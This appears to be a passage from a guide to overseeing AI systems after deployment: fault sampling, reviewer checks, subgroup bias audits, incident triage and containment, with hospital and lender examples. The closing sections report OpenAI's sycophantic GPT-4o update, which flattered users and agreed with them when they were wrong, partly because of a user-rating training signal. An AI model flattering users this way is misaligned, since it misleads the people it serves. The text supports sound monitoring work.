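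Weekly samples of 75 would take the same total effort. Each would normally contain about one fault, or two if the fault rate doubled, so the team could learn little about a doubling from a single week. But if 25% of summaries suddenly became faulty, a weekly sample would contain about 19 faults, and the team would know within days. A sensible schedule might use small weekly samples to catch sudden, large increases in faults, and combine them each quarter to measure the fault rate. Once a year, the team could check whether the criteria still fit the tool's purpose.

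The checks a system needs also depend on the risk of each use. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, suggests that administrative tasks may need only an audit afterwards, while decisions about diagnosis or treatment need stronger checks before anyone acts on them. Retrospective reviews cannot replace those earlier checks, because the reviews happen after patients have been diagnosed or treated.

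### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Many organisations rely on a person to check every output before use. Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, questioned this practice in November 2026. He gave the example of a rule that a clinician must look at each X-ray that an AI system has interpreted, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A brief glance satisfies the rule, but the hospital still doesn't know how often reviewers catch errors that matter.

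Suppose the system is wrong on 20 of 1,000 X-rays. A careful clinician might catch 18 of those errors and a hurried one might catch four, but the log would show 1,000 completed reviews in both cases.

There are good reasons to expect hurried reviews. Gaube and colleagues note that people struggle to stay alert during long periods of passive watching and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's answer over other evidence. Productivity targets can make both problems worse if they reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. Explanations from the AI system may not help much. Gaube and colleagues cite a study on selecting job applicants, which found that explanations didn't reduce the damage done by incorrect AI advice. They also warn that review can create an illusion of control, in which an organisation blames individual overseers for failures they had no real power to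 prevent.

Scheduled review avoids some of these problems because reviewers can take their time and don't see the system's verdict first. It is still tedious, because if one summary in 67 has a fault, a doctor may read for hours without finding one. The last summaries of the day probably get less attention than the first. Short sessions help, and so does shuffling the summaries, because otherwise the ones read by tired reviewers might all come from one ward.

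The best reply to Schabacker's objection is to measure the reviewers. The hospital can plant summaries with known faults among the real ones, as airport security services do when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If a reviewer catches 28 of 40 planted faults, her sensitivity is 70%, give or take 14 percentage points. The earlier calculation then needs a correction, because 300 summaries in which she found no faults would rule out only a rate of

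$$\frac{1\%}{0.7} \approx 1.4\%$$

As with two model judges, a second reviewer with the same sensitivity would raise the share caught to 91% and lower the figure to 1.1% if the two reviewers' errors were independent. This is probably the strongest argument for paying two doctors to read the same summary.

Invented faults in planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewers who know about the test may pay more attention than usual. The team can reduce the first problem by reusing real faults from past reviews. It must also keep the planted summaries out of the live patient record, where a colleague could act on them.

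A hospital can also ask a senior doctor to reread summaries that a reviewer passed. This checks the reviewer's performance on real cases, but it is inefficient when faults are rare. If 1.5% of summaries have a fault and the reviewer catches 70% of those, 100 passed summaries will contain about half a fault on average. A second reading is more useful for the risk-based sample, where faults are more common.

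Reviewers also need to maintain their own skills. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it, and cite a study of this risk among doctors who perform colonoscopies. A doctor who hasn't written a discharge summary for three years may be slower to notice what is missing from one, so reviewers could write a few themselves each month.

### Reports that oversight ends at launch

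It is unclear how many hospitals review their AI systems. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, says that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated and that re-evaluation is rarely funded, but it gives no count. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch.

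Yesil's article doesn't name the review or explain how the researchers chose the 12 studies, how long each study followed its system, or what counted as a formal mechanism. Its headline overstates the finding, because a study can leave out oversight that took place. Researchers who write about a launch may finish before the first annual review, and the guidelines they follow may not cover oversight. Evans (2026), a review of reporting guidelines for clinical decision support, finds limitations in how they cover the involvement of health professionals.

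Twelve studies is also a small sample. Even if they were a random sample of hospital deployments and reported everything, finding no formal oversight in any of them would be compatible with its presence in up to 22% of deployments. The result suggests that such oversight is uncommon, or at least that researchers seldom describe it. It can't show that oversight "vanishes" (Yesil's word) when software goes live.

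### Complaints from users and patients

Users see far more outputs than any review sample contains. In a study of generative AI services at Microsoft, people rather than automated monitors reported more than a third of incidents. But complaints don't measure how often a system fails. Suppose people report 2% of faulty answers, so ten complaints correspond to 500 faulty answers. If a new button makes reporting easier and the share rises to 6%, complaints will triple even though the system hasn't changed.

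According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, some people don't report problems because it is too much trouble, and others because they don't know they can. Patients face a further obstacle because many never learn that an AI system played a part in their care. The framework Agyei proposes includes communicating with patients and giving them ways to seek redress. For discharge summaries, this could be a single line saying that software drafted the text, with a phone number for corrections.

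Staff need a way to report problems that takes only seconds. A button next to the draft could attach the software version, the time and the ward automatically, so the doctor only has to write what is wrong. During the faults of August 2025, Anthropic's staff lacked a clear way to link complaints to particular changes, and these details would have made that easier. Someone should read every serious report the same day and tell the sender what happened, since people who never hear back tend to stop reporting.

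A single hospital may see a rare fault only once and dismiss it as bad luck. Shared reporting systems can connect such cases. According to Health Data Management, ECRI has extended its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI, and reports have begun to arrive. Rao and colleagues note that organisations have little incentive to share incidents, so such a network probably receives reports of only a fraction of them.

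### Tests by outsiders

People outside an organisation can test its system with questions that its staff never considered, as they did repeatedly with chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. A test that checks only facts would miss the recommendations, since a chatbot can recommend a candidate without stating anything false.

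Outside testers may not see the same version of the product as the public. For example, testers who send questions through a developer interface may miss safeguards that the provider adds only to its website. They can check for this by repeating part of the test on the website.

The failure rate also depends on what graders count as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% of those same answers failed when the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources.

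Outsiders may also apply criteria that a provider overlooked. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* notes that election rules vary between the 50 states. The Center regards each state's official election website as the best source for voters, but its study of nearly 1,000 answers found that chatbots directed people there less than half the time. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) examined differences between languages as well as accuracy and sources. The testers in an earlier test of five language models, covered in PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*, included election officials, whose local knowledge helps them notice when a chatbot sends voters to a polling place that doesn't exist.

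An error rate doesn't directly measure harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that about one in eight UK voters had used chatbots for answers around an election, and it found little evidence that the chatbots left people less informed. This is somewhat reassuring about political knowledge in general, but the study tested what people knew about key issues, and a voter who understands the issues can still lose their vote because a chatbot gave them the wrong deadline.

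Because outsiders usually can't see the logs, they can't tell how many users received a bad answer or why. The provider can find out by searching its traffic for similar questions. It can also add the questions that got bad answers to its regular tests, along with new variations, since a fix might work only for the exact wording the outsiders used.

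## Finding and correcting bias in a system in use

Suppose the hospital introduces an English-only symptom questionnaire. Patients who need an interpreter leave much of it blank, and the model's sensitivity for them drops from 80% to 70%. They account for 50 of the 500 patients who deteriorate each month, so the model misses five more of them. Overall sensitivity drops only to 79%, which is above the warning limit of 78%. If the questionnaire also helps the model catch five more of the other 450 patients, overall sensitivity stays at 80%.

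Real models have gaps at least this large. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026), a review of 87 publications, lists sensitivity gaps of 6 to 28 percentage points between groups defined by sex, age or race on two public collections of chest X-rays. Many studies give no subgroup results, and *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* recommends treating performance across groups in such cases as unknown rather than equal.

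### Which measures to compare

Besides sensitivity, teams usually compare false-alarm rates and calibration across groups. The false-alarm rate is the share of patients who trigger an alert among those who don't deteriorate. At the hospital, it is 1,200 out of 9,500, or 12.6%. A model is calibrated for a group if its predicted risks match how often members deteriorate. For example, about 20% of members with a predicted risk of 20% should deteriorate.

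Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) test bias audits on simulated patients in *KAISEN*. They argue that the decision a score is used for should determine which measure comes first. For sepsis alerts, they put missed cases first because each hour of delay leads to more deaths. When a model predicts death in hospital, a false alarm may lead doctors to start discussing limits on treatment too early, so unequal false-alarm rates could also do serious harm.

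When one group of patients deteriorates more often than another, a team generally can't equalise every measure of performance, so it has to choose which ones to equalise. The table compares 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients, using a model that has the same sensitivity and the same share of correct alerts in both groups.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 50 | 100 |
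| Caught, at 80% sensitivity | 40 | 80 |
| Alerts, if 25% are right | 160 | 320 |
| False alarms | 120 of 950 | 240 of 900 |
| False-alarm rate | 12.6% | 26.7% |

The false-alarm rate is twice as high for older patients. If the hospital brought it down to 12.6% without losing sensitivity, 41% of older patients' alerts would be right, compared with 25% of younger patients', so an alert would be stronger evidence of deterioration in an older patient. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a general version of this for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect, a calibrated score can't have the same average for deteriorating patients in both groups and also the same average for stable patients in both groups.

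In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 records from US veterans' hospitals to predict complications after surgery. The readmission model's sensitivity was 14 points lower for women than for men, although its AUROC showed no clear difference. Some gap is expected when women are readmitted less often and everyone has the same threshold, but the model still missed a larger share of the women who would be readmitted than of the men. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls choosing a fairness measure a policy choice, and clinicians and patients should have a say in it, as they should in setting the tolerated loss.

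### How many cases a subgroup needs

With only 50 events a month, the 95% margin on the sensitivity for patients who need an interpreter is 11 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for all patients, so a true fall of 10 points could easily pass for chance in any one month. If the hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, it needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} + 0.84\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}}{0.8 - 0.7}\right)^2 \approx 109$$

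deteriorating patients. Across all its patients, the hospital sees that many in under a week. In this group it takes more than two months, and by then the model has missed about 11 patients it would have caught before. The size of the group as a whole matters less, since only patients who deteriorate tell the team anything about sensitivity.

The simplest remedy is to pool several months of data. Pooling three months cuts the margin of error from 11 points to about 6, but it also hides part of any recent change. If sensitivity fell to 70% only in the third month, the pooled figure would be 77%. Pooling is therefore better for detecting a lasting gap than a new one.

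When ground truth requires paid review, the team can label more cases from the group it is worried about. If a tenth of all patients need an interpreter, the monthly review of 300 random discharge summaries would include only about 30 of theirs. At the usual fault rate of 1.5%, the review would find no fault in those 30 in most months. Reading 300 summaries from this group alone would reveal a tripled fault rate in most months, but it would take two doctors a total of another 100 hours. The team also has to exclude the extra cases from the overall fault rate or give them less weight.

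A sequential test, which checks the evidence after every patient, would detect the fall to 70% after roughly 70 events on average, or about six weeks, with the same error rates. But nobody knows in advance when it will end, and an unlucky run can last well beyond 109 events. Alarm limits are also hard to set. When Roy and colleagues used CUSUM charts to track gaps between groups, false alarms and missed changes depended much more on which simulated patients were in the data than on the disease. A limit tuned on one set of patients didn't carry over to another.

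All these methods get harder to use as the number of groups grows. A hospital that tests 20 groups with the Bonferroni correction needs about 230 events in each to detect the same fall, and a group with 50 events a month takes four and a half months to reach that number. It is better to agree on a short list before launch, although the list may leave out the group the model serves worst. Dolin and colleagues consider finding the worst-affected groups an unsolved problem.

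Some groups are too small for any test to detect unequal treatment, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how small. For example, if a lender rejects 30% of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least six rejections for the difference to be statistically significant. If the lender rejects 80% of applicants, it could turn down all 13 members of a group and the result still wouldn't be significant at the 5% level. An audit that finds no gap should therefore state the smallest gap it could have detected in each group, so that readers can tell whether the groups were treated equally or the audit had too little data.

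### When the target itself is biased

Sensitivity, false-alarm rates and calibration compare a model's output with a recorded outcome, so they can't reveal a fault in that outcome itself. The best-known case involves a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year.

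For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access to data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital: the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, and the patients' later health records. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

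The researchers compared patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Blood pressure and laboratory results also showed more severe illness in Black patients at the same score. To estimate the effect on access, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure depends on measuring need by the number of chronic conditions.

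The algorithm didn't use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, and by that standard it looked fair. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost underestimated how much care Black patients needed. To explain the lower costs, Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

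A health system could have checked calibration by race every month against the algorithm's own target, cost, and found nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional validity check as a target, because it reliably measures how much care people use.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

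| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, while that group's share of all costs fell by about four points. Doctors, who made the final decisions on enrolment, had corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

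After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This result comes from rescoring stored data. The study ended before the manufacturer released a corrected product, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients received care.

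The invented hospital could have a similar problem. If it counts a patient as deteriorating only when staff move them to intensive care, and staff are slower to move some patients than others, the model can have equal sensitivity in every group and still miss the patients staff overlook. Checking the scores against a second outcome that depends less on staff decisions, such as blood results, is a good safeguard. But measurements can also be biased. Roy and colleagues cite a study in which pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients.

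*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a tool that compares possible targets using little data. The paper reports that 1,024 patient records were enough to find the least biased of the three targets in the table. The researchers already knew which target was biased, so a new case would be a harder test.

### Choosing a correction

The right correction depends on the cause, which sometimes lies outside the model. If an English-only questionnaire produced the gap, the hospital should translate the questionnaire. The diagnosis can also be wrong. Roy and colleagues tested a method for telling whether a gap comes from inputs that stand in for group membership or from faulty labels. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly, but when they gave it the wrong list of suspect inputs, it identified none of 48 cases and gave no sign that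 it had failed.

Deleting race from a system's inputs, as people often suggest, can remove a direct source of harm but may not remove all bias. An older formula for kidney function, for example, gave higher results for Black patients, which could delay their referral for a transplant. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more specialties and institutions have given up tools that take a patient's race into account. The cost algorithm, however, was biased even though it had no race input, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that models can infer patients' race from medical images.

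When the choice of target causes the bias, the main remedy is to change the target, because a better forecast of cost would have left the bias in place. This requires clinicians who can say what the programme is for and data that measure it. The new target may also be biased. A count of diagnosed conditions, for instance, leaves out illness in people who rarely see a doctor. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the cost algorithm to study how the choice of inputs affects who gets selected. A team that changes the target should review the inputs too, since some may reflect access to care more than illness. Changing the target has a legal advantage, because nobody's score has to depend on their race. But the provider usually has to make the change, and a change to a medical device may need a regulator's approval.

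Recalibration adjusts the scores to match the observed risk. If patients who need an interpreter deteriorate 30% of the time when the model predicts 20%, the hospital can raise their scores. This makes the scores more accurate but may not equalise error rates between groups. When Roy and colleagues recalibrated each group separately, the gap in error rates narrowed in only 19 of 48 simulated runs.

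Recalibrating a model for everyone at once has no more predictable an effect on gaps between groups. Davis and colleagues followed their surgical models for ten years and recalibrated each one whenever its overall calibration got worse, which happened two to six times per model. Gaps between groups changed over time with and without these updates, a pattern known as fairness drift. Some updates narrowed a gap and others widened it. A team should therefore compare every candidate update with the current version in each group before releasing it.

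Using a separate threshold for each group changes error rates directly. In the same simulations by Roy and colleagues, separate thresholds narrowed the gap in all 48 runs, but raising sensitivity this way also produces more false alerts. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold for patients who need an interpreter. The model again catches 40 of the 50 instead of 35, but alerts for the group rise from 140 to 240 a month. The share of alerts that are correct drops from 25% to 17%, and nurses may take them less seriously.

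Separate thresholds also raise the most serious legal problem, because two people with the same score are treated differently based on their group. US law generally forbids lenders from doing this by race or sex. A hospital would need legal advice before doing it by race, or by language, which can be a proxy for national origin. Recalibrating groups separately raises the same question. Lowering the threshold for everyone avoids it, but lowering it enough to raise the hospital's overall sensitivity from 80% to 90% would add 2,900 alerts a month.

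Retraining can help if the model learned from too few members of a group. Alluhaibi found that unrepresentative data was the most commonly reported source of bias, accounting for 38% of instances in the review. The team can collect more cases from the group or give the existing ones more weight. But if it puts heavy weight on a few hundred patients, the model may learn patterns specific to them, and accuracy may fall for everyone else. Using group membership in training but not to calculate the score is probably easier to defend in court than using separate thresholds, though the law is unsettled.

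Withdrawing a model ends its benefits as well as its harm. If nurses without alerts would spot only 60% of deteriorating patients who need an interpreter, turning off a model that catches 70% would leave those patients worse off. Turning it off for that group alone would deny them a tool that everyone else has, which is hard to justify ethically and may be illegal. The case for withdrawal is stronger when a tool rations something scarce, as the cost algorithm did, because each place given to a healthier patient is taken from a sicker one. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* raised the question of whether and when a change in fairness should lead to a pause. A team can settle this for its own tool by setting an action limit for each group large enough to measure.

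### When demographic data are missing

The team can make these comparisons only if it knows which group each patient belongs to. When the training data lack this information, *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* recommends comparing health outcomes between groups at the site where the model is in use. But the site's records may also be incomplete, and patients who don't report their group may differ from those who do.

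Addresses are one substitute. UC Davis Health in California has a model that predicts emergency visits and hospital stays. *BE-FAIR*, the framework its researchers developed to check the model, uses neighbourhood measures of deprivation alongside race and gender. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how the researchers compared predicted with actual visits in each group. Neighbourhood data can reveal a gap linked to poverty, but they are little help in finding one that affects a minority living throughout the city. The comparison could also miss a group that stays away from hospital when ill, because it relies on recorded visits.

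Another substitute is to infer ethnicity from names and addresses, as some US lenders do. Inference errors hide part of the gap. Suppose 30% of the people assigned to a group don't belong to it. If sensitivity for true members falls from 80% to 70%, the measured figure falls only to 73%, and the team needs about 217 events instead of 109 to detect the change.

Organisations could avoid these errors by asking people directly, but many object to that. Supporters argue that an organisation can't correct a disparity it can't see, and the cost algorithm is evidence for this, since researchers found its bias using patients' self-reported race. Opponents worry that the data could leak or that someone could later use it to discriminate. People with good reason to distrust an institution may also refuse to answer, which leaves the data weakest for the groups most at risk.

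The law sometimes requires and sometimes restricts collecting the personal data used to check for bias. US lenders must collect race for most mortgages but generally may not ask about it for other consumer loans, so a bank can audit its mortgage model far more easily than its credit card model. EU law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin and health, but the AI Act makes a limited exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems.

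On balance, the case for collecting the data seems stronger where people can decline to answer and the organisation keeps their answers from anyone making decisions about them. A small audit team could hold the data separately and publish only error rates for groups above a minimum size. This would leave out the smallest groups, whose results would be too uncertain to use. Davis and colleagues had data on 1.7 million operations, but their comparison by race covered only Black and White patients because other groups were too small. The data included about 12,600 operations on Native American patients over 11 years. At the overall death rate of 1%, about 125 deaths would be expected, barely enough to detect one 10-point fall in sensitivity.

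The team can run a simple, partial check for bias in a generative system without demographic data. They change only the name or sex in a patient record and compare the drafts the system produces from the two versions. This can show whether those details affect the draft, but not whether real records for one group are less detailed or less accurate to begin with.

### Whether organisations measure subgroups after launch

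The best figures come from a survey of US hospitals that Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. Among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 74% had checked at least some of their models for bias, and 57% had checked all or most of them, up from 44% a year earlier. Another 21% answered "don't know". In the same survey, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch.

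The survey asked about bias and monitoring in separate questions, so a hospital that checked for bias once before launch and now tracks only average accuracy could answer yes to both. The hospitals also reported on themselves, usually through whoever knew most about their information technology, and only about half replied. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, report almost the same figures for bias checks, but they used the same survey, so this isn't independent confirmation. They also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% to 17% in a year. A hospital that doesn't know who developed its model would have trouble getting bias in it corrected.

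Published research offers less evidence of monitoring. In Alluhaibi's review, only 7 of 87 publications described monitoring fairness after deployment, even though the review set out to find work on bias. Most studies of bias use stored data and never reach deployment, so this count reflects what researchers study more than what hospitals do. Overall, the evidence suggests that many US hospitals have checked some models for bias, but it doesn't establish how many keep checking.

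Federal requirements in the United States are getting narrower, which matters most for what hospitals can learn from suppliers. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their record software. The HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, introduced transparency requirements for predictive models in certified record software, according to *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, a summary for hospital governance teams. To help hospital leaders act as federal requirements shrink, Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, offers a checklist to use before buying a tool, sample contract clauses and criteria for keeping race as an input. Large hospital systems may be able to insist on the contract clauses. Small hospitals have less bargaining power, and Runquist suggests a tiered approach for them.

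Whatever the federal rules require, a hospital can still measure the model's sensitivity by group on its own patients. But without the supplier's information, it may be unable to explain a gap it finds, because it doesn't know which patients the supplier trained the model on or exactly what outcome the model predicts.

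## From alert to repair

Suppose a lender's AI system handles 200,000 cases a day and a fault produces wrong answers in 0.5% of them, or 1,000 a day. The fault affects 3,000 cases if the lender stops it in three days and 30,000 if it takes thirty. Halving the delay prevents as much harm as halving the fault rate.

The delay builds up over several stages, and a different person is usually in charge of each. The table shows who might handle each stage at the invented hospital.

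| Stage | Who decides | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Anyone who sees a problem can report it | Staff take a bad output for a one-off |
| Triage | The maintainer on call sets the severity and picks a team | The report goes to the wrong team or waits behind false alarms |
| Containment | The senior nurse on the ward, or the doctor responsible for the tool | Nobody on duty has the authority to stop the system |
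| Diagnosis | The lead maintainer, with the provider | A restart erases the evidence |
| Repair | The provider or the maintainers | The change breaks cases that used to work |
| Proof of repair | A clinician who had no part in the repair | The tests cover only the reported examples |
| Notice and redress | A hospital executive | The people affected hear late or never |

### Delays in Microsoft's incident records

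*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows where some of this time goes at Microsoft. It compares hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 with an equal number from the company's other cloud services.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
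| False alarms among incidents raised by monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate (normalised units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Severe incidents ended by an improvised fix | 22.4% | 54.7% |

Reports from people took longer to resolve than automatic alerts. An automatic alert usually identifies the failing service and often links to a troubleshooting guide. The right team received 90.7% of automatic alerts first time, while 14.3% of reports from people had to be forwarded to another team. Incidents with a guide ended sooner, though this may be partly because engineers write guides for faults they already understand.

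The study also examined causes and fixes, but only for severe incidents. Code bugs caused 21.5% of them, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes. Writing, testing and releasing new code takes time, so engineers usually ended the disruption some other way. They rolled back a change in 15.2% of cases and improvised in 22.4%, for example by limiting the requests of one customer who was overloading a service. Another 19.7% of incidents ended without intervention. These figures cover only how the immediate disruption ended, so they don't show how often anyone later repaired the cause.

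The comparison is limited because all the data come from one company, and 45.9% of its generative services were still in development or preview, when monitoring is often immature. Only 14.5% of the severe incidents involved bad outputs. The rest were slow services and failed deployments, so the data cover outages better than wrong answers. They also exclude bad answers that nobody reported. Microsoft hid the real times, so a unit could be an hour or a day. Chen and colleagues write that generative incidents took 1.83 times as long to mitigate, but their own averages give a ratio of 1.72. But the gap appears at every level of severity, so a different mix of incidents is less likely to explain it.

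Triage is also hard because organisations have no shared scale of severity. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes this and adds that AI, unlike older high-risk industries, has no widely used system for recording near misses. A hospital can write its own scale, based on the worst likely harm in one case and the number of cases a day. On that scale, a wrong drug dose in two discharge summaries a day should outrank a wrong phone number in 300, even if a pharmacist caught both doses in time.

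### Options for containment

A team can switch the system off, restrict it, hand its work to people or roll it back. Suppose a laboratory feed breaks on wards that have 100 of the hospital's 500 deteriorating patients each month. On those wards, the model now catches 40 patients instead of 80. Elsewhere it still catches 320 of 400. Suppose also that without alerts, nurses would notice 60% of deteriorating patients in time, and that an older version of the model, which doesn't use laboratory results, would catch 74%.

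| Option | Patients caught each month, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Leave the model on | 360 |
| Switch it off everywhere | 300 |
| Roll back to the older version everywhere | 370 |
| Switch it off only on the affected wards | 380 |
| The same, with extra nurse rounds that catch 80% there | 400 |

Switching the model off everywhere is the worst option here, though it may look cautious. Restricting the model works well, but only if the team knows which wards the fault affects. Extra rounds require nurses who are free and still used to working without alerts. If the team didn't yet know how far the fault extended, rolling back to the older version might be the best choice, but it would achieve nothing if that version relied on the same broken feed.

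Removing a useful system can also harm its users. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It restored GPT-4o as an option within days, after protests under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% described depending on the model, often for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how common these losses were. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study of the same movement, found that users also discussed notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether the replacements were ready.

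GPT-4o's removal was a product decision, not an emergency, so OpenAI could have given more notice. A team trying to contain a fault often can't give notice, but it can immediately tell users what has stopped, why, and what to use instead. Users' attachment to a system is weak evidence that it is good for them, since users were attached to GPT-4o, which flattered them more than its replacement did.

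### Authority to suspend and restart

If the lender's fault appears on a Friday evening and only a committee that meets on Monday can stop the system, the system will process about 3,000 cases in the meantime. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, the patient safety nonprofit, advises hospitals to decide who can stop a tool before they introduce it. Health Data Management divides the question into three decisions: overriding the system immediately, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again.

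At the invented hospital, any nurse could override an alert for one patient, the senior nurse on duty could suspend the model on a ward, and the doctor responsible for the model, or a deputy on call, could suspend it everywhere. Letting ward staff suspend the model will lead to some unnecessary suspensions, which is acceptable if each lasts an hour or two and staff have a plan for working without it. If suspensions are disruptive, the hospital can require a second person to confirm any that last longer than an hour.

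Agreeing on these roles is harder during an incident. The people who know the system best may have built it or argued for buying it, and they may be reluctant to believe it is failing. A nurse who suspects a fault may fear blame for stopping an expensive tool, so the hospital should say in writing that it won't punish staff who suspend a tool in good faith.

Restarting the system should be a separate decision from repairing it, because everyone is under pressure to return to normal. Someone who did not make the repair should approve the restart, after checking the repair against criteria written before the incident. For the broken feed, the criteria might be 24 hours of complete laboratory results and correct scores on 200 saved cases. The contract should state whether the hospital can switch off the software itself or has to ask the provider, and how quickly the provider must respond. A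 drill will show whether the arrangement works outside working hours.

### Finding the cause

Containing a failure can destroy the evidence needed to diagnose it. Before restarting the system or rolling it back, maintainers should save the logs, the failed cases, and the exact versions of the model, prompt and settings, unless doing so would prolong serious harm. *Open Problems* also recommends keeping records of approvals and design changes, since the cause may be a decision that nobody reviewed.

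The same symptom can have many causes. Chen and colleagues trace unexpected outputs to faulty hardware, wrong settings, code bugs and misuse by customers. Diagnosis therefore often starts with what changed just before the fault appeared. If the supplier made the change, the hospital may never find out. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap test that requests a single token (a word or part of one) from a supplier's model every hour and checks whether the token probabilities have shifted. Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 commercial services and found 37 suspected changes in 29 of them. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two suppliers said they couldn't share details. The test can show when a model probably changed but not whether its answers got worse, so the hospital would still need to run its own prompts.

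Changes that are harmless separately can also cause a fault together. For an update with five changes, testing each one alone takes five tests but would miss this kind of fault, while testing every combination would take 31. Starting with the complete update and removing one change at a time is usually more practical. If the fault disappears, the change just removed is at least part of the cause.

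### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which tended to flatter users and agree with them even when they were wrong. OpenAI withdrew it within about five days, but the version it restored was also sycophantic, though less so.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

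Before launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss the problem. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Users preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. People often enjoy flattery, so this test was likely to favour a sycophantic model. OpenAI launched the update and later said this was the wrong decision.

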